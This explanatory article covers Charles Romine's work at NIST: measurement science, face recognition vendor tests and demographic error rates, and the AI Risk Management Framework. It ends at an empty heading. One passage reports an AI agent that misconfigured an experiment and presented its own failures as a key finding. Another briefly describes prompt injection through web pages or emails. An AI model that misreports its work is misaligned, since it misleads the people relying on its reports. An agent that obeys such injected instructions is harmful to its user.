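# Charles Romine on measurement science and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

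## Who is Charles Romine, and what did he mean by trustworthy AI?

Charles H. "Chuck" Romine is an American mathematician and science administrator. From 2011 to 2023 he directed the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. In testimony to Congress and in interviews, he argued that people can rely on artificial intelligence only if somebody measures the properties that make it reliable and builds standards on those measurements. His staff applied that principle when they tested face recognition software and when they wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guidance that NIST published in January 2023.

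### Measurement and standards

NIST was founded in 1901 and is not a regulator. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that coordinates standards-writing in the United States, describes NIST's mission in *People on the Move* as promoting American innovation and competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. NIST officials like to trace this work to the Constitution. In *NIST’s Alignment with Administration Priorities*, Szakal and Sunder (2025) cited the clause that lets Congress fix the standard of weights and measures, and described standards as a basis of trust for consumers and trade.

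Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of what to measure, how to measure it, and how far to rely on the result. Someone buying two pounds of apples, for example, cannot check the grocer's scale and does not need to, because an inspector has tested it with known weights. Somebody else has compared those weights with better ones, and so on up a chain that ends in a national laboratory. People tend to forget to ask how far they can rely on a result, but a reading of 2.00 pounds means little until somebody knows whether the scale could be off by a hundredth of a pound or by a quarter of a pound.

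No instrument can determine how much error a shop scale should be allowed, so scale makers, shopkeepers and inspectors have to agree on a limit. When interested parties write down such an agreement, usually in a private body, it is called a voluntary consensus standard. It becomes binding only when a law or contract adopts it, as state laws do for shop scales.

NIST works near the top of the chain. James Kushmerick, who directs its Physical Measurement Laboratory, described calibration services in nine areas to the agency's outside advisers, according to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes, June 10-11, 2025* (2025). ITL is NIST's computing laboratory. It had a budget of $160 million, nearly 400 employees and about 200 guest researchers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's official biography, *Charles H Romine*. Its staff develop measurements, tests and standards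 for the security, reliability and usability of information systems, and for their ability to work with one another. Romine (2019), in a set of slides titled *NIST AI Activities*, drew the work as a path from fundamental research to applied research, then to standards and best-practice guides, and finally to adoption. For AI, the difficulty comes at the start of that path, because privacy has no equivalent of a reference weight.

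### Romine's career, and which words are his

Romine earned a doctorate in applied mathematics at the University of Virginia and spent 15 years at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where he worked on algorithms for supercomputers. He managed an applied mathematics program at the Department of Energy from 2001, then became senior analyst for information technology at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2004. He joined NIST in 2009, took over ITL in 2011, and became associate director for laboratory programs in 2023, overseeing all of the agency's laboratories. These dates come from the National Academy of Public Administration's *Charles Romine*. He became acting director of NIST on January 1, 2025, after the director, Laurie Locascio, left at the end of 2024 (ANSI, *Movers and Shakers*, 2025). He held that post for six weeks at most, since Craig Burkhardt was acting director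 by February 10 (Axios, 2025). In June 2025 NIST named Shyam Sunder to Romine's old job over the laboratories. Arvind Raman joined from Purdue University as permanent director in July 2026 (NIST, 2026).

Much of what appears under Romine's name is agency language. Officials who bring prepared testimony to Congress state their agency's position, often in sentences that colleagues also use. The phrase "cultivating trust," for example, appears on Romine's 2019 slides, in his Commerce Department biography, and in prepared testimony by Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's AI program. His answers to lawmakers' questions and his interviews are closer to his own views. The fullest of these on AI in general is NIST's *Trustworthy AI*, a question-and-answer piece from January 2020. It ran on the agency's own blog, so an editor presumably reviewed it, but the questions are informal and include one about *The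 Terminator*.

### The argument of the January 2020 interview

Romine declined to define AI once and for all, telling NIST's interviewer that ten people in a room would give eleven definitions. He said NIST would never settle the question alone, but would work out an answer with the wider community. In the meantime he needed a working definition, because an executive order of February 2019 had told the agency to plan the government's part in writing AI standards, according to an archived NIST page. He used a narrow one, in which an AI system exhibits reasoning and makes some kind of automated decision "without the interference of a human."

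Romine's definition fits the AI agents of late 2026 better than it fit much of the AI of 2020. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, choosing each step itself and using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Romine's main example in the interview was face recognition, in which software scores how alike two faces are. He praised an arrangement in which a trained person works alongside the software, but his definition, read strictly, excludes that arrangement.

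He also called the definition a moving target, and it is still changing. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The order keeps AI's existing legal definition but gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The only consultation the order cites is a social media poll about the name, which is not what Romine had in mind. ITL's AI division has changed its title to match. The page for NIST's *SI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division* still gives its purpose as strengthening trust through measurement, testing, guidance and standards, so Romine's program has survived the renaming.

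Romine used "trustworthy AI" to mean AI with certain properties, and he named resilience, security and privacy. He said that systems need these properties to be useful and for people to adopt them without fear. Trustworthiness in this sense is a property of the system itself, so advertising can make people trust a product more without making it more trustworthy. This is why Romine thought a measurement agency had something to offer.

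The list was not fixed. His 2019 slides also included accuracy, reliability and robustness, and toward the end of the NIST interview he added usability and interoperability. Bias comes up only in the interviewer's introduction. He said little about privacy except that people need protecting. He was more specific about security, saying that a system should be able to resist an attack or, perhaps more importantly, at least detect that it is under one. Agents have made that second requirement harder to meet. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads, and an agent that mistakes them for its user's wishes does not detect the attack. An agent with access to someone's mail and files can also leak far more than a smart speaker in the kitchen.

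Resilience got the most attention. Romine wanted AI systems to "fail gracefully," so that they would not cause a disaster and could recover well enough to carry on. A system trained to operate in one environment may fail catastrophically outside it, which is a serious matter if it is running a railway or a power grid.

This is the most useful idea in the interview, but it needs some changes before it applies to an agent. Romine spoke of the boundaries of a system's "nominal operating environment." Nobody has drawn those boundaries for a general-purpose agent, which is sold for almost anything a person does at a computer. Failures have also become harder to notice. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real work from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. One task was to run a small pilot experiment on other language models. OpenAI's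 GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text those models could use too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Nothing crashed and no one was harmed, so in a sense the agent met Romine's standard. But it did not detect its mistake, and a reader who trusted the write-up would have believed something false. A test of graceful failure for agents would first have to check whether the agent can detect that it has failed.

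Romine admired companies' ability to invent things that people did not know they wanted. But he told NIST that they seldom combined the push to market with hard thought about how to measure the properties that would matter later. He did not say why. One likely reason is that customers can see a new feature in a demonstration but cannot see resilience until it is missing. A good method of measurement also helps a firm's competitors as much as the firm that paid for it. Romine wanted NIST to supply the groundwork, in partnership with an industry many thousands of times the size of NIST's budget. He expected demand for this work to grow as AI moved from entertainment into critical infrastructure.

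Romine's complaint still holds. In 2020 he could assume that AI's abilities were obvious and that only its trustworthiness was hard to measure. By 2026 its abilities had become hard to measure too. The best-known measure of them comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. METR has human experts time themselves on more than a hundred software tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's "time horizon" is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a warning on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Time horizons also don't measure security or privacy, which Romine had wanted measured.

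Romine thought neglect would lead to a consumer backlash. People would decide that these products were too easy to compromise and revealed too much about them, and would say "get them out of my house." He seems to have been thinking of household gadgets, but the political opposition of 2026 is aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning it while people in both industry and government were calling for a pause in the most advanced development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A proposal from two progressive legislators is weak evidence of what consumers want, and it hardly confirms his forecast. It does suggest that he misjudged which fear members of Congress would act on, since he had told people not to worry about superintelligence.

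### Takeover and augmentation

The interviewer brought up *I, Robot*, *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* and asked Romine what he would say to people who are frightened of AI. He told NIST that some of it was overhyped, but that there were risks, which could be pretty high if nobody managed them ahead of time. He also said that "for the foreseeable future" AI systems would be "too fragile and too dependent on us" for anyone to worry about them taking over.

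Both of his reasons concern what the systems could not yet do. He did not argue that a capable AI would have no dangerous goals, or that people could always switch it off. His argument therefore gets weaker as the technology improves, and he did not say how long the foreseeable future would last. His list of trustworthy properties does not address dangerous goals either. Security concerns outside attackers and resilience concerns unfamiliar conditions, so a system that worked well in familiar conditions toward something its owners did not want would still meet both criteria. He came closest to addressing this problem when he said that people need to be able to trust AI to make the right decisions in medicine or transportation.

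For a single bounded piece of work, the systems are now much less dependent than they were. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. From that one prompt, without further help, it made a video with a twist ending that Mollick thought was about as good as a human expert's. The test was generous because the video didn't have to meet a specification. Epoch's tasks did have specifications, and the two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. Hong and colleagues counted that as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better on clearly defined jobs such as coding and worse on those that called for judgment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*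 (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November, which included those two models, and found that none of the six models reached the employee standard.

So "fragile" is still a fair word for AI on open-ended work, but "dependent on us" is now a poor description of AI on tasks that fit in a single well-specified assignment. Neither Mollick nor Epoch tested whether an AI system could take control of anything, and a model that does badly on a graphic may be very good at something more dangerous. Romine's warning about managing the risks early still holds, but his reassurance is harder to repeat. In 2020 he could base it on weaknesses that anyone could see. Someone repeating it today would need measurements, and would have to say which weaknesses they meant and how long those were likely to last.

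Romine thought the real revolution would be AI that augments human intelligence. His evidence was a study in which a trained face examiner paired with the best algorithm did substantially better than either did alone. Most of the work in Epoch's test still loosely fits that picture, because the model produces a draft and a person has to find and fix the mistakes. But Hong and colleagues, who ran the test, expect this arrangement to end one task at a time as models reach the standard. They have already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now leaves part of that job to AI.

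## How did facial recognition tests show what measurement can do?

Romine could draw on his own laboratory's measurements when he spoke about face recognition. NIST had worked on biometrics, the identification of people by traits such as fingerprints and faces, since the 1960s, and had tested face recognition software since 2000. Romine testified about those tests four times between June 2019 and February 2020, before two House committees. Lawmakers repeatedly asked him how accurate the technology was, and he said it depended on the software, the kind of error they were worried about and the intended use.

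### How the test works

Facial recognition software reduces each photo to a set of numbers and compares the two sets to score how alike the faces are. Whoever runs the software chooses a threshold, and a pair of photos that scores above it counts as a match. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so choosing a threshold means deciding which mistake is worse.

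In one-to-one verification, the software compares a face with a single photo, to unlock a phone or check a passport. In one-to-many search, it compares a face with every photo in a database to identify someone. A false positive can let an impostor in during verification, while in a search it can give a detective an innocent person's name.

NIST tested software for both jobs in its Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). In 2023 it split the program into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which continues the work Romine described, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, which covers software that analyzes a single photo, for example to estimate a person's age.

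Romine explained the rules of NIST's tests in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, his prepared testimony for January 2020. Any organization in the world could submit an algorithm at any time, free of charge. Most algorithms came from company research laboratories and a few from universities, and some were prototypes that were not for sale. NIST gave developers no training data and prohibited the software from adapting to the photos it processed during a test. It kept most of its photos secret because a developer who had them could tune an algorithm to them, much as a student could memorize a leaked exam. NIST published the results under each developer's name.

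Published test results are useful to buyers. In 2018 NIST ran 127 algorithms on 26 million police mugshots of 12 million people, and the best failed in only about 0.25% of searches. In the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), the transcript of a June hearing, Kimberly Del Greco of the FBI said that the bureau had used the results to choose a replacement for its algorithm, which she described as 85% accurate. The new one put the right person first 99.12% of the time. At the same hearing, Gretta Goodwin of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that the FBI had deployed its earlier system without measuring how often it returned the wrong people.

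A single accuracy figure can conceal that gap. Romine told the committee that the best algorithms were about 99.7% accurate. Representative Thomas Massie asked which of the two errors that figure measured. Romine believed it was false negatives and promised to check. Massie then described how his younger son unlocked his brother's phone by furrowing his eyebrows and changing the shape of his mouth. This was a false positive, and a low false negative rate does not measure how often those happen.

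### What NIST found in December 2019

For its best-known face recognition study, NIST measured both kinds of error separately for groups defined by sex, age, and race or country of birth. It calls a difference in error rates between such groups a demographic differential. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI supplied the images, which averaged just over two per person. Measuring false negatives requires at least two images of the same person.

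NIST published the results on December 19, 2019, as Interagency Report 8280, and Romine presented them to Congress four weeks later. In one-to-one verification, false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. Women had more false positives than men, and the young and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. Asian, African American, Native American and Pacific Islander faces had more than white faces. Most of the algorithms followed this pattern, including those from Europe and the United States.

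Some algorithms developed in Asian countries showed no such dramatic difference between Asian and white faces. If the large gap came only from the photos, or from something about Asian faces that makes them hard to tell apart, every developer's software should have shown it. The exception suggests that developers can reduce the gap, and the most obvious possible cause is the mix of faces on which they train their software. Romine mentioned that possibility but said that NIST had not studied causes.

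NIST could not easily have explained its results, because it tests algorithms as "black boxes," as Romine put it in June. Its staff see the scores but not how the algorithms work. When Representative Ayanna Pressley asked why most algorithms did worse on children, he could only speculate that young faces have fewer distinctive features.

For one-to-many search, NIST again measured more false positives among women and African Americans with most algorithms, particularly among African American women. But some algorithms, including some of the most accurate, gave similar rates across these groups.

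### Large ratios of small numbers

The practical meaning of a factor of 100 depends on the rate it multiplies. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people in one group. The table shows what happens if the rate in another group is 10 or 100 times higher.

| False positive rate | Wrong matches in 100,000 comparisons of different people | Comparisons judged correctly |
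|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 (10 times higher) | 100 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 (100 times higher) | 1,000 | 99% |

Participants in the January 2020 hearing drew opposite conclusions from this arithmetic, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020). Carolyn Maloney, who chaired the committee, called the factors of 10 to 100 "staggering." Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replied that the best algorithms had error rates of 0.01%, so a rate ten times higher would still be only 0.1%. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group, pointed out that even a hundredfold increase gave 1%, and that only four of 116 verification algorithms had exceeded that rate for any group when NIST tested them on mugshots.

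Everyone's arithmetic was right. The ratio measures how unevenly errors are distributed between groups, while the absolute rate measures how common they are. If two groups in the table each go through 100,000 comparisons, one at the lowest rate and one at the highest, 99% of the wrong matches fall on the second group. Loose wording can exaggerate the difference or hide it. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told the committee that some systems were 100 times less accurate for Black and Asian people. In the table, errors rise a hundredfold while accuracy falls from 99.99% to 99%. A company selling that software could also truthfully advertise it as at least 99% accurate for everyone, and few customers would guess that error rates differed a hundredfold between groups.

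Small ratios can matter too. Suppose an algorithm fails to match 1 in 400 pairs of photos of the same person in one group, and three times as many in another. Over 100,000 attempts in each group, that makes 250 failures in the first and 750 in the second. The ratio is only 3, but the gap of 500 failures is about half the widest gap in the table.

Castro's reassurance is weakest for searches, because a search makes so many comparisons. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *About Face* (2020), chairman Bennie Thompson described a well-known example as he opened the July 2019 hearing. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition product, by comparing a picture of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 28 members, and nearly 40% of the false matches were people of color.

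Congress has 535 voting members, so the test involved about 13.4 million comparisons. If the software made one wrong match for each of the 28 members, its false positive rate was about 1 in 480,000, far lower than any rate in the table, but it still linked about one member in twenty to someone else's arrest. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, each search would have returned two or three wrong matches on average, and at 1 in 100 it would have returned 250.

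The ACLU had set the threshold at 80%, which Representative Jimmy Gomez, one of the 28, described as Amazon's default. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false matches. Romine recommended choosing a threshold to suit the use, and adding a fingerprint or iris scan where more certainty is needed.

Parker argued that none of this matters much to the police, because their software usually returns a fixed number of candidates, typically about 50, and a person decides whether any of them is right. He said NIST itself had called the false positive differentials immaterial in that setting. This is true of the software's role, because it returns a full list whoever the suspect is. But nearly every face on that list belongs to the wrong person, so the risk of a false accusation depends on the person who reviews it.

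### The algorithm, the context and the whole system

Romine's message changed little over the four hearings, though he became more confident of it. In June 2019 he said that differences by age, sex and race remained after five years of extraordinary progress. His staff had not finished the statistical analysis, so they could not yet say whether the differences were significant, but he expected the best algorithms to be reducing them. He later said he had made the same point in July, and in January he told Representative Carol Miller that the finished study confirmed it.

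Romine sometimes put this more strongly in conversation than in writing. His prepared testimony said that some of the most accurate search algorithms performed similarly across demographic groups. When Representative Robin Kelly questioned him, he said that the most accurate ones showed no substantial demographic effects in searches. The written version is safer to rely on, and because it covers only some of the most accurate algorithms, a buyer still has to look up the particular one.

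Romine also reasoned in his testimony that more accurate algorithms make fewer errors and should therefore have smaller differentials. That holds for absolute gaps, but not necessarily for ratios. If an algorithm cut wrong matches from 10 in one group and 1,000 in another to 1 and 100, the gap would be much smaller, but the second group would still have 100 times as many. Kelly asked how long it would take for the technology to become almost always accurate for every group, and Romine said he did not know.

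He instead told Kelly that anyone discussing face recognition has to know the algorithm, the context and the overall system. To illustrate the importance of context, he compared software that looks for Aunt Muriel in family photos, where a mistake would do almost no harm, with software that identifies a suspect. He would not say which uses the government should allow, because he regarded that as a question for policymakers.

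The system includes everything around the algorithm, such as the camera, the lighting, the database and the people who act on the result. NIST tested none of these. Representative Katie Hill asked in June how the Transportation Security Administration should measure the accuracy of its airport trials. About 25,000 passengers a week passed through the trial terminal in Atlanta, so even a system that was 99% accurate would make errors on about 250 of them each week. Romine told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that his staff were not expert in testing full systems.

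Romine's testimony for the February 2020 hearing, *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)* (Romine, 2020), was nearly the same as his January testimony, but added that NIST was working with the Department of Homeland Security on standards for the quality of face images. Customs and Border Protection, the department's border agency, was claiming a match rate above 98%. Thompson objected that this rate left out travelers whom the camera had failed to photograph properly, for example because of lighting or skin tone. A laboratory test on finished photos cannot count those travelers either. Thompson also understood that NIST had not tested the agency's current algorithm for the December study. His remarks open *About Face* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2020), the second volume of hearings under that title.

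NIST had also measured people, who are part of the system too. In the study behind Romine's enthusiasm for augmentation, researchers gave a hard face-matching test to professional forensic examiners from several countries, other trained reviewers, "super-recognizers" (untrained people with a gift for faces) and control groups. The specialists beat the control groups, and the best algorithm performed about as well as the best examiners. Romine told the June hearing that pairing two people or two algorithms did little better than using one alone. Only pairing a person with an algorithm produced a large gain. One plausible explanation is that people and software make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's.

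This supports having an examiner check the software's work, as the FBI said it did. It gives much weaker support to handing a list of candidates to any police officer. Gomez cited NIST's warning that people tend to believe a computer's output, and that those without special training struggle to identify strangers. Representative Rashida Tlaib said she had watched a search in Detroit in which the software matched a male suspect with a woman.

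### What the tests left out

Developers chose whether to take part, and the study that Congress was discussing did not include Amazon's Rekognition, which had misidentified 28 members of Congress. Whittaker said that Amazon claimed it could not modify Rekognition to meet NIST's requirements, but she plainly doubted this. Romine told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that NIST had been discussing the matter with Amazon for some months. Parker's explanation was that the tests excluded products that run in the cloud, like Amazon's, and products that use infrared cameras, like Apple's.

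The 189 algorithms also did not reflect what people were using. Brenda Leong of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, said that large government and commercial customers overwhelmingly used the better ones. If so, a count of algorithms makes the problem look more common than it was. The figures describe software from 2019, so they don't show the error rates of products on sale in 2026.

Most of NIST's photos came from official files, where people tend to face the camera in decent light. Tlaib cited an earlier NIST study of faces in live video, in which accuracy fell as low as 60%. Romine agreed that blurred images and faces in profile are much harder to match.

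Whittaker objected to the choice of test photos. She worried that standards could mask harm, and cited Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular set of test photos that showed mainly white men and did not come from NIST. Suppose 90% of the faces in a test belong to a group with a 1% error rate, and 10% belong to a group with a 10% error rate. The overall error rate is 1.9%, which seems acceptable but isn't accurate for either group.

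NIST had faced a similar complaint. In May 2019, Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, told the committee that one prominent NIST dataset was 75% male and 80% lighter-skinned. Romine conceded in June that NIST's photos as a whole did not represent the population, but said there were enough of them to analyze the effects of race, age and sex. That is a good answer to the averaging problem, because a group's error rate does not depend on how many other people are in the test. But it does not help with a group that the records do not identify. When Gomez asked about transgender people, Romine said that NIST had not analyzed their error rates and that he was not sure how it would get the data.

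## How did his laboratory turn measurement into the AI Risk Management Framework?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which Romine's laboratory wrote between 2021 and January 2023, is a 42-page guide to finding, measuring and dealing with the risks of an AI system, with no test or passing score. It concerns the whole system, including the people who run it, whereas NIST's face recognition tests covered only algorithms.

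### From the executive order to publication

In August 2019, NIST finished the standards plan that the executive order had called for earlier that year. Tabassi, speaking for NIST, described the plan to a House subcommittee in September 2022. The plan recommended partnership with industry, cooperation with other countries, and more research to give standards a sound scientific basis. She said that existing software standards could meet some of AI's needs, but that problems such as bias and explainability required new ones.

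Congress then directed NIST to write a framework for managing AI's risks. The directive was in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which passed as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. NIST began in July 2021 and issued a formal request for information. It held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper in December 2021 and on drafts in March and August 2022, according to testimony from NIST. It published version 1.0 of the framework on January 26, 2023.

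Representative Frank Lucas asked Tabassi how NIST had arrived at its definition of trustworthiness. She said that people had proposed many definitions, and that NIST had used workshops, listening sessions and public comments to converge on one "to the extent possible." The definition was therefore negotiated, as is the error that inspectors allow on a shop scale. Its wording kept changing until late in the process. In September 2022 Tabassi described trustworthy AI as fair, with bias "managed." The final text has "harmful bias managed" and explains that bias is not always bad.

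Tabassi did most of the public work on the framework. She had been at NIST since 1999, and in 2022 she was the laboratory's chief of staff and the federal coordinator for AI standards. NIST's publication record lists her as the only author of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (Tabassi, 2023). She testified again in October 2023 as the laboratory's associate director for emerging technologies, according to the House Science Committee's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023). MeriTalk quoted her testimony on "identifying, mitigating, and minimizing risks and potential harms." The same phrase appears in her 2022 statement, so some of her testimony is agency language too.

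Romine directed the laboratory throughout, but he seems to have said little in public about the framework. In his prepared testimony for a June 2022 House hearing, *Privacy in the Age of Biometrics* (Romine, 2022), he mentioned the draft in half a sentence, as one of several NIST documents that took privacy into account. That is not enough to show what he thought of it.

### The privacy model

Romine's testimony is more useful on the NIST Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide from 2020 that has much the same design as the AI RMF. NIST modeled it on an older guide to cybersecurity. The framework sorts an organization's privacy work into five functions (Identify, Govern, Control, Communicate and Protect) and breaks each into smaller outcomes. An organization picks the outcomes that suit its own systems and the laws that apply to it.

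Romine explained that NIST treated privacy as a matter of degree. Checking a fingerprint against a copy stored on the owner's phone carries less risk than checking it against a central database, which thieves could steal or officials could later use for something else. Some uses need a central database, but the operator can still reduce the risk, for example with encryption that allows calculations on data without revealing them.

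Romine made the point more directly when Representative Jay Obernolte questioned him, in the House Science Committee transcript *Privacy in the Age of Biometrics* (2023). He said that the risk depended on the context of use and was not inherent in the data. He also said that an organization can cause privacy harm without a security breach, by using data in a way that people did not expect. On that view, a laboratory cannot give a photo a privacy score, because a photo that is harmless in one place can be damaging in another. It can only help the photo's owner or holder think through each use.

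### Risk and the seven characteristics

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A common mistake with small consequences can therefore matter less than a rare one that does severe harm. NIST lets organizations decide how much risk is acceptable, within whatever limits the law or their industry sets. But where severe harm is imminent or already happening, or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment should stop until people can manage the risks.

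In a hypothetical example, a state agency plans to build a chatbot on a commercial language model to answer questions about food assistance. The table lists the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with a question about the chatbot for each.

| Characteristic | What it means | A question about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does its intended job, and keeps doing it under expected conditions | Does it state the eligibility rules correctly every time? |
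| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Could a wrong answer leave a family without food? |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and surprises, and degrades gracefully when it must | Can a user trick it into revealing another person's case? |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs | Do users know that it is a machine, and where to complain? |
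| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it reached an output and what the output means | Can it point to the rule behind an answer? |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity | What happens to the medical details that users type in? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and operators have dealt with harmful bias and discrimination | Is it as accurate in Spanish as in English? |

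All three properties that Romine stressed in 2020 appear here, including graceful failure. Bias is now listed separately, and usability and interoperability are no longer included.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and warns that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic. The characteristics can also conflict. For example, hiding personal details in a small dataset may make a system less accurate. Measurement can reveal such a tradeoff, but NIST says the choice depends on the values at stake. It also calls trustworthiness "a social concept," which differs from the engineering properties Romine had described three years earlier.

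### Four functions, applied to a chatbot

The second half of the framework lists 72 outcomes for an organization to aim at, which NIST groups under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. An organization may choose among the outcomes rather than treat them as a checklist. Governing continues throughout. Most organizations would start the other three functions with Map, and return to each function as the system or its surroundings change.

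**Govern** covers responsibility. Before the agency buys anything, it decides which executive answers for the chatbot, which laws apply, who trains the staff and who may shut it down. It also plans for a failure at the company that supplies the language model and for retiring the chatbot.

**Map** covers context. The agency writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Telling Mrs. Alvarez whether she qualifies is a riskier purpose than explaining the rules in general. She may never apply if the chatbot wrongly tells her that she does not qualify, and she loses an afternoon on a form if it wrongly tells her that she does. The agency estimates how likely and serious each harm is, consults people outside the project, including some who depend on benefits, and decides whether to go ahead.

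**Measure** has the most outcomes, 22 of the 72. The agency chooses measurements for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most serious. It tests the chatbot before launch, in conditions close to real use, and keeps testing it afterward. People who did not build the chatbot help assess it. The agency records its test questions and methods, states how uncertain the results are, and checks how well its measurements work.

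Suppose that caseworkers write 1,000 test questions based on real calls, and get these results.

| Language | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| Spanish | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

The overall figure of 4% doesn't show the gap between languages. The Spanish figure is also uncertain. It is based on only 200 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 12%. The agency still has to sort the errors by type, because wrongly discouraging an eligible person does more harm than wrongly encouraging an ineligible one.

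This test cannot count the worst harm. Someone whom the chatbot wrongly turns away may never apply, and the agency will have no record of it. NIST tells organizations to document any risk or characteristic that they will not or cannot measure, and asks them to consider other ways of tracking such risks. It adds that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low. The agency could phone a sample of people who used the chatbot but never applied, and have a caseworker go through the rules with them.

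This instruction is valuable because people easily mistake a missing number for a zero. But it is also weak, because an agency could record its most serious risk as unmeasurable, launch the chatbot anyway, and still satisfy this outcome.

**Manage** covers what to do about the results. NIST's four options for a serious risk are to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept it. The agency could send every question about a particular person's eligibility to a caseworker. It could hold back the Spanish version until that version improves, though Spanish speakers would then have no chatbot. It documents the risks that remain, gives users a way to appeal, watches for changes in the supplier's model, and tells the people affected when it finds an error. The framework does not specify whether an 8% error rate is tolerable.

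### Does trust rest on metrics?

In her written testimony of September 2022, Tabassi said that each characteristic needs its own measurements, and that accuracy alone cannot show whether an organization should use a system. The more harm an error could do, the fewer errors people should tolerate. Answering a question from Representative Randy Feenstra, she gave the example of a tool that screens for cancer. Doctors need to know whether it is accurate, works equally well for different groups, breaks easily, or could leak the patient records used to train it. The tool also has to explain its findings, and patients need a different explanation than physicians do.

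NIST's history also supported Tabassi's case. Besides its fingerprint tests, NIST had long run tests of text search, which it credits with significant advances in search technology. In both cases, though, people could largely agree on the right answer, such as whether two prints came from the same finger or whether a document was relevant to a search. Fairness and privacy are harder to check against a known answer. Tabassi acknowledged that NIST's work was only a small portion of the research that trustworthy AI would require.

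Arun Ross, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, described the gap at the June 2022 privacy hearing. He had recommended altering face images so that software could still recognize a person but could not work out their age, sex, race or health. Obernolte doubted that this protection would last, because encryption that was safe ten years ago can fail against faster computers. Ross agreed, telling the House Science Committee that "what is lacking here is privacy metrics" and that any such metric would have to keep changing, since software may later be able to extract what it cannot extract today. He thought better mathematics could solve the problem. Romine said later in the hearing that neither technology nor policy would solve it alone.

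Early in the framework, NIST lists difficulties in measuring risk, most of which would apply to the chatbot. The company that supplies the language model may not reveal how it tested the model. Laboratory results may not hold in real use. Experts have not agreed on reliable measures for many risks, and existing measures can be too simple, or people can game them. The model may be too opaque for anyone to explain an error. The agency also needs to know how often its own telephone staff are wrong, because an error rate of 4% means little without a human baseline.

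At the September 2022 hearing, Representative Bill Foster asked whether the discussion was converging, given that AI's behavior was growing more complex faster than anyone could categorize it. Charles Isbell, then dean of computing at Georgia Tech, said it wasn't, because the problems were growing exponentially while the solutions were linear, though he thought real progress was still possible. Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI sells tools for overseeing AI, saw some convergence, as long as people chose their measurements for each use. Isbell's answer has since proved more accurate for general-purpose models, and Singh's for narrow products such as the chatbot.

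In another exchange, Representative Brad Sherman asked whether anybody was working out how to get useful computers without getting self-awareness or a survival instinct. Tabassi, speaking for NIST, said that she was not aware of such research at its laboratory and did not know about research elsewhere. The same gap had been present in Romine's 2020 interview. The framework that followed four months later mentions catastrophic risks and the ability to shut a system down, but it offers no way to measure whether a system has goals of its own.

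### Measuring the models of 2025 and 2026

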